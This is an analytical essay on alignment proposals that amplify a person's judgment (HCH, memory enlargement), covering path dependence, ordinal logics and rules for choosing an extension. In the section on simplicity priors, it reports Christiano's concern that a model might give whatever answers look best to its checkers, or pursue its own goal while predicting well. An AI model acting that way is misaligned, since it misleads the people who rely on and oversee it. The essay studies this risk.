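Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can illustrate a simplified version of Turing's trick. Consider a rule that lists the axioms of T_ω one at a time and checks the next even number after each one. If that number isn't the sum of two primes, the rule adds the axiom 0 = 1. If the conjecture is true, the rule never adds 0 = 1, so it lists exactly the axioms of T_ω. If the conjecture is false, the list includes 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. So if we add an axiom that this list is consistent, we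 can prove Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines.

Turing proved that for every true statement of the form "all numbers have property P", where a computer can check P for any given number, some choice of rule works in this way. Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that the proof makes no real use of the earlier consistency statements, and that the truth of the statement being proved is already in the description of the axioms. The theorem therefore doesn't help us discover mathematics, because nobody could know that the rule lists only the axioms of T_ω without knowing that the statement is true. Turing understood this, and wrote that "this completeness theorem as usual is of no value."

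Solomon Feferman extended the result in 1962 by adding statements of soundness, which assert that whatever a theory proves is true. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, describe two versions. Local reflection makes this assertion separately for each sentence. Uniform reflection makes it for a whole family of sentences at once, such as one for every number. Turing had conjectured that repeated local reflection could reach every truth of arithmetic. Feferman showed that it can't, but uniform reflection can if the stages are described suitably. No single route reaches all the truths, because it would give a complete theory of arithmetic whose axioms a computer can list, which Gödel had ruled out. Feferman also found one length that is enough to reach any given truth by some route. Pakhomov and colleagues conclude that the length of the shortest route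 can't measure how strong a statement is.

For the memory proposal, this means that "each stage trusts the one before" is an incomplete instruction. Someone also has to say how a stage identifies its predecessor, and could hide a verdict in that description. But the memory proposal uses only finite stages, and Turing's difficulty arises only after all the finite stages, provided that everyone starts from the ordinary list of axioms. His routes also never contradict one another if each rule lists what it is supposed to list, because every added axiom is then true. They differ only in how much they prove, whereas the two orders of the dossier lead to opposite answers, yes and no.

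Logicians have tried to exclude the tricks. Turing suggested using only carefully selected descriptions of the stages, but according to *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024), there is still no general account of what makes a description natural. Feferman (1998) writes in *Ordinal logics* that without a clear rationale for choosing descriptions, the approach is problematic for its intended purpose. Later researchers limited the choice by requiring people to recognize a description as legitimate before using it.

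Mathematicians' experience is more encouraging. Walsh reports that the theories they use in practice, even those with very different motivations, don't diverge in what they prove about whole numbers. The known exceptions come from logical tricks. In judgment, though, path dependence could also arise on routes that aren't contrived, such as reading two objections for every point in favour.

### An answer that repeats itself

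Without a depth limit, HCH has to be a fixed point, a way of answering that stays the same when the person can consult it. In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it objected that there are probably many fixed points and that some might be weird. One might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. In another, every copy might insist that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. A person who received such an answer and believed it would pass it on, so the definition of HCH doesn't exclude such fixed points.

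Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined unless the queries are well-founded, even if we know exactly who the person is. Queries are well-founded if every chain of questions eventually reaches someone who answers without asking anyone else. Her answer determines the answer of the person who consulted her, and so on up to the top. Christiano thought that ruling out bad solutions would take work, and he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one without that work.

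A depth limit makes the queries well-founded, but the limit verdict can then depend on the starting policy, which is how the person answers at depth 0. Suppose that at each later depth she puts the same yes-or-no question to three copies and goes with the majority. If each copy independently says yes with probability p, she says yes with probability

3p² − 2p³.

The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1, and the starting policy selects one of them:

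| Depth | Chance of yes, starting at 0.6 | Chance of yes, starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Starting points of 0.501 and 0.499 also lead to opposite limits. If a predictor is used in place of her at depth 0, a bias too small for anyone to notice could determine the final answer.

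With a depth limit, the universal answer can appear only if someone in the tree comes up with it herself, but a deep tree contains many people. Suppose each person consults ten copies, has one chance in a thousand of coming up with the universal answer herself, and always repeats it if any copy gives it to her. The probability that the person at the top gives some other answer is 0.989 at depth one, 0.895 at depth two and 0.33 at depth three. At depth four, with 11,111 people in the tree, it is about 0.00001. In the limit, the universal answer would be the verdict on every question.

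It's hard to believe that any text could control every reader, and one miscopied word might end its control. Ordinary moods could be more durable, because a gloomy report makes its reader gloomy, and she then writes another gloomy report, even if she changes most of the words.

Developers could bar randomly chosen people from asking questions instead of limiting the depth. The tree is certain to end only if people ask at most one question on average, so if the others ask three each, at least two-thirds must ask none. Developers could also choose a solution by a rule, such as taking the least fixed point, which gives an answer only where the process forces one.

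### Is it harmless if every route is acceptable?

Perhaps path dependence doesn't matter as long as every route ends somewhere acceptable. People's mature opinions depend on which teachers they had and which books they read first, and we don't dismiss those opinions as worthless. Two sensible judges may give the same burglar different sentences within the range the law allows. If developers would be content with any of the limit verdicts, they could choose a route at random and train the system on the result.

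This answer works well for a question such as how to lay out a park, but it's much less convincing when the question is whether a man was at the scene of a burglary, because yes and no can't both be true. A careful person might have taken either route, so neither verdict is necessarily foolish. But if the verdict depends on the order of the pages, the developers would do better to train the system to be unsure.

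The response also can't cover every route, since by Riemann's theorem we can reach any level of support by reordering the dossier. Its defenders have to say which routes count and show that they all end acceptably, even though no one can follow any of them to the end. A complete test of acceptable verdicts would make the sequence of reasoners unnecessary, because developers could train the system on the test. A rough test that rejects only terrible verdicts might be easier to find, and the response is most plausible if developers have one.

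Whoever chooses the route can also choose the verdict. A developer who wants a no from the original dossier can get it by putting in three objections for every two points in favour, without hiding or inventing anything. Choosing the route by lottery would prevent this, but a separate lottery for each question could produce answers that don't fit together. Suppose one route leads the system to recommend a hospital in the north of a city and none in the south, another leads it to recommend the reverse, and either plan would be fine. If developers draw lots separately for the two sites, there is a one in four chance that the system recommends both hospitals and the same chance that it recommends neither.

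## Is there a principled way to choose one extension?

Developers who don't want to leave the choice of extension to a lottery, or to somebody who prefers one of the verdicts, need a rule that picks an extension for a good reason. Such a rule should pass four tests:

- Match: the extension gives the person's own verdicts at every capacity she has.
- Uniqueness: the rule picks exactly one extension.
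- Settling: that extension's verdicts approach a limit.
- Independence: developers can apply the rule without already knowing which verdicts are right.

The independence test comes from Kripke, who objected that it is circular to prefer the bigger brain that adds because adding is right.

A rule can pass all these tests and still give verdicts that nobody would want an AI system to imitate. One example is the rule "copy her verdicts up to stage 7, then always answer no". It matches her verdicts, it picks one extension, its verdicts settle by stage 8, and nobody needs the right answers to apply it. A rule also needs some connection with her judgment that would make people care about the limit verdict.

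### The smallest departure from the actual person

Counterfactuals are statements about what would have happened if things had been different, such as "If I had missed the bus, I would have been late." To judge this one, we imagine a morning much like the real one, except that the speaker missed the bus. Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) based their accounts of counterfactuals on this kind of similarity. On both accounts, "If A were so, C would be so" is true, roughly, when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. Stage n could then be the person as she is in the most similar world where she has n places in memory.

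This rule must match her at stage 7, because she already has seven places and no world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself. It also gives a reason to reject a successor who starts to answer no at stage 57, since a sudden change of habit is a departure from the actual world that more memory doesn't require.

But several worlds may be equally similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* gives the example of a man of 32 who wonders how old he would be if he were older. He might be 35, or he might not. Lewis allows ties between worlds, so he can hold that "If I were older, I would be 35" and "If I were older, I wouldn't be 35" are both false. Stalnaker holds that there is always exactly one most similar world, so one of the two statements must be true. He adds that our standards of similarity are vague, so it can be indeterminate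 which one is true, just as it can be indeterminate whether a reddish-orange patch is red. If the person's thousand-place self answers yes in one of the closest worlds and no in another, neither account gives developers an answer to copy.

There may also be no closest world. Lewis imagines a one-inch line being longer than an inch. Worlds where it measures 1.1 inches, 1.01, 1.001 and so on are each more similar to ours than the one before, without end. Lewis therefore prefers to say that "if A were true, C would be true" holds if some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but not C. It follows that if the line were longer than an inch, it would be shorter than 1.1 inches, shorter than 1.01 and shorter than every later number in the series, although no line longer than an inch could meet all these conditions. Stalnaker replies that in most contexts tiny differences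 don't count, so worlds stop becoming more similar to ours once the difference in length falls below some threshold, perhaps a millimetre.

Memory places come in whole numbers, but the strength of a connection between two brain cells can vary continuously. Developers could limit the size of brains and describe them only to a fixed precision, which would leave finitely many candidates. With finitely many worlds, at least one is always closest, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* point out, but several could still tie.

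Developers would also have to decide what "smallest" measures in a brain. Suppose one design for stage 8 adds a thousand cells and changes nothing else, but the woman now answers 30 out of 1,000 familiar questions differently. Another design adds five thousand cells and adjusts two million connections, and she answers all the familiar questions as before. The first design changes her brain less, but changes her behaviour more. Counting changes is not straightforward either. John Pollock described a circuit in which two lights both come on if one switch goes up, or if two other switches go up together. If both lights were on, which switches would be up? The single switch involves fewer changes, but both changes in the pair are needed, since putting either switch down again would turn off at least one light. Pollock used the circuit to argue for looking at minimal changes instead of overall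 similarity.

A measure of similarity that works for small additions may be useless for large ones. Podlaskowski and Jones point out that a human brain's structure might be unable to support unlimited memory, so the builder would eventually have to replace it with another kind. Philosophical accounts of similarity don't supply a measure for such a replacement. Stalnaker and Lewis agree that which similarities matter varies greatly with context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), philosophers developed similarity accounts mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, and attempts to use them to determine which particular counterfactuals are true have attracted intense criticism.

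The worst difficulty is that the smallest change might be to add memory she never uses. A woman who has a thousand places and leaves 993 of them empty keeps all her old habits and verdicts, so she resembles the actual woman more closely than someone who fills them. Every later stage would then give the same verdicts as stage 7. We could require her to use every place, but we would have to specify how, which is what the rule was supposed to determine.

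### The simplest program that fits her behaviour

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff formalized scientists' preference for simple theories as a prior, which is the set of probabilities someone assigns before seeing the evidence. His prior gives a computer program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. To choose an extension, developers would list the programs that reproduce all the person's verdicts up to stage 7 and keep the shortest.

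This deals well with contrived extensions, because an arbitrary exception takes extra bits to write down. Suppose that three programs fit her verdicts on the dossier, and that their lengths in two programming languages are as follows:

| Program | Bits in the first language | Bits in the second language |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up everything | 100 | 112 |
| Ignores trifles | 115 | 104 |
| Adds up everything until stage 56, then answers no | 120 | 132 |

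In the first language, the program that adds up everything has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of the program with the exception at stage 56, and 2^15 (32,768) times the weight of the program that ignores trifles. But the second language has a basic instruction for "count only what matters", so there the program that ignores trifles has 2^8 (256) times the weight of the program that adds up everything. If she answers yes only when the support exceeds 0.7, the limit verdict is therefore no in one language and yes in the other. Developers might prefer the simpler language, but they would first have to choose a language in which to measure simplicity.

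Evidence can never correct a bad choice of language here, because no verdict from the person's own stage 8 will ever arrive. Mathematicians usually regard the choice as harmless. A program in one language can run in another with a translator, so the two lengths differ by at most the translator's length, and enough evidence will outweigh that difference. Solomonoff proved that if a computable process generates the data, the expected total of his predictor's squared errors is finite, even over an endless sequence, but that requires the data to keep coming.

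Training a neural network on her verdicts wouldn't avoid the choice either, because the network has its own inductive bias. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Christiano's complaint that neural networks use the "wrong universal prior, one that fails to really capture our beliefs". He worried about two kinds of simple program that would fit all the evidence. One gives the answers that would look best to the people checking it, which may be simpler than giving accurate answers about things they can't check. The other has its own goal and predicts well only as long as good predictions serve that goal.

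The first kind is a particular danger for the memory proposal. Developers can compare a program with the actual person only on short dossiers. A program that tells a seven-place reader whatever she would find convincing might pass every comparison and be shorter than one that weighs a thousand considerations. The natural remedy is to rank programs by how plausible she finds them instead of by length. But some programs may be too long for her to judge, which brings back the problem larger memory was meant to solve.

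The simplest program's verdicts need not converge, either. If her first seven verdicts on the burglary dossier alternate between yes and no, the simplest continuation is to alternate forever. A program that fits her verdicts exactly must also reproduce her mistakes. If developers allow the program to disagree with her where she seems to have been careless, they must decide how many bits shorter it has to be to justify each disagreement.

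### Letting each stage choose the next

The person could choose the extension herself. At stage 7 she looks at several designs for stage 8 and picks the one whose judgment she would trust most. Stage 8 then picks stage 9, and so on. She can choose a successor who counts trifles if she has ignored them only for lack of memory, or one who still ignores them if she does so on principle. This avoids imposing an outsider's idea of good judgment on her, and a later stage can correct an earlier choice.

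But a mistake may also lead her to choose successors who repeat it. Suppose she answers yes if the support exceeds 0.7, and distrusts any design that contradicts her present verdict, as people often distrust advisers who disagree with them. With seven places, she finds support of 0.760 and answers yes. A successor who counted everything would find 0.635 and answer no, so she rejects that design for one that ignores any consideration less than a seventh as heavy as the heaviest. Her successor also finds 0.760, sees no reason to doubt the verdict, and passes on the same cut-off. If she had started with six places, she would have found support of 0.617, answered no and chosen a cut-off of a sixth, and the verdict would have stayed no for ever. The limit verdict therefore depends on whether she starts with six places or seven, and in neither case would a later successor notice anything wrong.

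That later stages approve of the earlier ones' choices is therefore weak evidence that those choices were good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of brainwashing in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). Someone who could turn a person into a paperclip maximizer could probably also make her believe afterward that the process had shown her the truth.

Small steps are a sensible precaution, because the actual person can understand a reasoner with eight places more easily than one with a thousand. But small steps can still add up to a large change. If each stage accepts a successor who disagrees with it on one question in a hundred, and on different questions each time, stage 107 could disagree with stage 7 about everything. Developers could also require the actual person to approve every stage, but she couldn't follow the reasoning of the much later ones.

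The rule also picks a single extension only if her choices are definite. Carlsmith suspects that someone's choice of how to work out her values might depend on the weather, what she had for breakfast or the order in which she read some books. If so, her answer to which of these choices best represents her may depend on such things too. And her choices need not lead to verdicts that settle, since she might prefer successors who never close a question.

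### Accepting only what every extension agrees on

Developers may not have to pick one extension. Stalnaker treated ties between possible worlds with supervaluation, which Bas van Fraassen had developed in 1966. On this method, a statement counts as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague terms precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. So it is neither true nor false that the man of 32 would be 35 if he were older, but it is true that he either would or wouldn't be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Swanson later showed that the method can also handle cases with no closest world. For the memory proposal, developers would list the admissible extensions and accept a limit verdict only if every extension on the list leads to it.

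How much this leaves unanswered depends on the list. Suppose three extensions agree with the person through stage 7. The first adds up everything and approaches support of 0.693. The second ignores minor considerations and stays at 0.760. The third also adds up everything, but after stage 7 it takes two objections for every point in favour, so it approaches 0.347. Suppose also that the dossier is used for ten decisions that need different levels of support, from 0.1 for making a phone call to 1.0 for sending somebody to prison.

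| Support must exceed | Adds up everything | Ignores trifles | Two objections per point | Accepted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 | yes | yes | no | none |
| 0.7 | no | yes | no | none |
| 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 | no | no | no | no |

Four of the ten questions go unanswered, although the first two extensions disagree about only one. With three extensions and yes-or-no limits, the number is always

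(d₁₂ + d₁₃ + d₂₃) / 2,

where d₁₂ is the number of questions on which extensions 1 and 2 disagree, and likewise for the other pairs. Whenever the three aren't unanimous, one of them disagrees with both of the others, so adding up the disagreements between pairs counts each unanswered question twice. Here that gives (1 + 3 + 4) / 2 = 4. Three extensions that each disagree with the others on 10% of questions would leave 15% unanswered.

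Verdicts shared by every extension on the list are unlikely to be accidents of one construction, and they are consistent with one another if each extension's limit verdicts are. But adding an extension can reduce the number of shared verdicts and can never increase it. If the list includes every way of ordering the later considerations, Riemann's theorem implies that none of the ten questions has an answer. If an extension only has to match the person through stage 7 to get on the list, no question about any dossier has an answer, because an extension can always switch to the opposite verdict at stage 8. Such extensions must be kept off the list, and supervaluation doesn't include a way to do that.

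### Tracing answers back to their source

Kripke's 1975 theory of truth suggests a way to choose among the many solutions that HCH has when there is no depth limit. Kripke began with no sentence counted as true or false. In the first round, "Snow is white" becomes true because snow is white. In the next, "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true. The process continues until another round would add nothing. The result is called the least fixed point because everything in it also appears in every other fixed point. Kripke called the sentences that receive a value in this process "grounded", and the liar sentence is not among them.

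Suppose the person can leave a question blank and put questions to copies of herself. Consider these three:

- A: "Do the first seven considerations support the claim by more than 0.7?"
- B: "Does a copy answer yes to A?"
- C: "Does a copy answer yes to this question?"

In each round, she gives an answer only if the answers already available settle it.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | blank | blank | blank |
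| 1 | yes | blank | blank |
| 2 | yes | yes | blank |
| 3 | yes | yes | blank |

She can answer A without help, because the support is 0.760. To answer B, she needs a copy's answer, but that answer traces back to A, so B is grounded. C depends only on itself, so either yes or no would be correct if every copy gave that answer. Both are fixed points, and the least fixed point leaves C blank. A depth limit of the kind that followed from Christiano's concern about well-founded queries would also give answers to A and B, but its answer to C would depend on what the person at the bottom happened to say.

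Once an answer appears, it never changes. If each answer relies on only finitely many others, any answer that ever appears does so after finitely many rounds. A question about an infinite list, such as whether copies answer yes to all the sums with nines, might need a round that comes after every finite round.

Using the least fixed point requires that she never take back an answer when more answers come in. But a careful reader of the burglary dossier changes her answer with every new consideration. Under this rule she could answer only if nothing she might still hear could change her mind, so she would leave the question blank forever. Most verdicts about evidence are open to revision like this. The least fixed point also doesn't determine what a reasoner with eight places would do with the eighth. We can use it to choose among ways of completing a tree of ordinary people only after we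 have chosen the person and how she uses what her copies tell her.

### Discovering an extension or making one

All these rules require a further choice, such as a measure of similarity, a language or a list. Carlsmith argues that choices like these may themselves be exercises of a person's values. He is discussing the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it under idealized conditions. He was once inclined to accept this view but came to doubt that it could supply a standard with authority over her.

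Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something the actual Carlsmith has no concept of. The being says it is a little like happiness, or abstract jazz. The actual Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and the being tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether the being has seen something precious that he can't see or has simply gone wrong.

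If there were an independent truth about value, the answer would depend on whether the enlargement had made the being better at finding it. But on the view that Carlsmith is examining, the idealized verdict makes things valuable, so it has no independent truth to match. He considers three other ways to identify the right procedure:

- The facts might single one out, for example the procedure that gives a person full information. Yet knowing all the facts doesn't tell her how to resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. It doesn't tell her whether to trust her feelings in a calm hour or a passionate one, either.
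- Her actual attitudes might do so. But she may be torn about procedures too, and it isn't obvious why her opinion about how to decide should overrule her opinion about what matters. If a method she endorses would make her give up something she loves, she may reasonably blame the method.
- Her idealized attitudes might do so. But this assumes that we already know how to idealize her, and a great many procedures would produce someone who approves of them.

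Extra checking doesn't remove the problem. If ten copies of her think about each step for a thousand years, she can still ask why it wasn't a hundred copies for a million years. Carlsmith concludes that at some point she has to decide whom to trust, and that in doing so she partly creates her values instead of discovering them. He admits he hasn't fully worked out what it would mean to choose this way without choosing arbitrarily.

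His argument applies best to questions such as whether a quiet life is better than an ambitious one. It is much weaker for the burglary, because the man either was at the scene or wasn't. Developers could compare extensions on old cases in which the truth later came out, and prefer those that had judged well. They still couldn't check judgments based on the enormous dossiers, but this is the usual problem with applying a method beyond the cases it was tested on.

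Someone who also wants there to be facts to discover about values has several replies. One is to reject the view Carlsmith is examining and hold that some things are good whatever anyone would think of them. An extension would then be right if it tracked those truths. But people disagree about what is good, so developers would have no agreed answers to check an extension against. A rule that favoured extensions with the right values would also fail the independence test.

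She can also hope that nearly every sensible way of enlarging a person ends with much the same values, and that the differences between measures and languages disappear in the limit. Developers could look for signs of this convergence by comparing several constructions at the stages they can build, though agreement at those stages wouldn't prove agreement later. Carlsmith accepts that convergence might happen but denies that it would bind anyone. When a friend was distressed to think that his idealized self might turn out to be like the villain Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. Someone who believes in discoverable values would reply that the friend could be wrong to reject it.

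Another reply is to use the standards of reasoning that have worked in subjects where people can check the results, such as physics and mathematics. If scientists have done well by preferring simple theories, perhaps simplicity is a good guide to ethics too. Carlsmith asks why it should be. Simplicity helps in science because the truth there is often simple, but on the view in question ethics has no separate truth to be simple.

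A more modest reply is to accept some vagueness. People can be bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everybody else. Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible idealization of him would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can call those things mistakes even if his idealized selves disagree about much else. This seems the best reply, because it doesn't depend on unseen convergence or on agreement about the nature of value. But it supports only a partial standard, and the proposal was meant to give a verdict on every question.

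### Combining the rules

No rule passes all four tests without help:

| Rule | Match | Uniqueness | Settling | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest departure | yes | no, because of ties | not guaranteed | yes, if developers choose the measure without regard to the verdicts |
| Simplest program | yes, if the fit is exact | yes, given a language and a way to break ties | not guaranteed | yes, if they choose the language in the same way |
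| Each stage chooses the next | yes | only if her choices are definite | not guaranteed | yes |
| Agreement of all extensions | yes | no, but it gives one partial set of verdicts | yes, for the verdicts it accepts | depends on how they draw up the list |
| Least fixed point | yes, if she never takes back an answer | yes, given how she uses her copies' answers | yes, with some questions left blank | yes |

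Combining simplicity with supervaluation removes some of their faults. Simplicity can supply the list that supervaluation lacks, since developers could admit every program that is at most 18 bits longer than the shortest one. With the lengths given earlier, this rule admits the program that adds up everything and the one that ignores trifles, and excludes the one that starts to answer no after stage 56. The result is the same in both languages, even though the simplest program differs between them. With a margin of 10 bits, the choice of language would matter again, because only one program would qualify in the first language and two in the second. No modest margin helps with a language designed to make strange exceptions short.

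The person can then shorten the list. She can't follow a dossier of a million considerations, but she can understand a short description of how a successor would treat one. If she rejects the extension that takes two objections for every point in favour, the number of unanswered questions in the example falls from four to one. If she also decides that trifles should count, it falls to none. This gives her authority over the choice without having to approve verdicts she couldn't check. It works best if she decides before anyone has calculated where each extension leads.

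Tracing approvals the way Kripke traced truth would make self-endorsement somewhat safer. A stage would count as approved only if a chain of approvals led from it back to the actual person. This would rule out a reasoner approved only by itself. It wouldn't have stopped the woman who carried her cut-off from stage 7 to every later stage, because each approval in that chain was sound.

The remaining choice is partly about how cautious to be. A longer list protects against a bad extension but leaves more questions for developers to handle another way, and the right balance depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The rest of the choice is about what counts as good judgment, such as whether many small objections should outweigh one serious reason. Developers can decide that themselves or leave it to the person, who would have to decide with the memory she has now, because the version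 of her with more memory isn't defined until she does.
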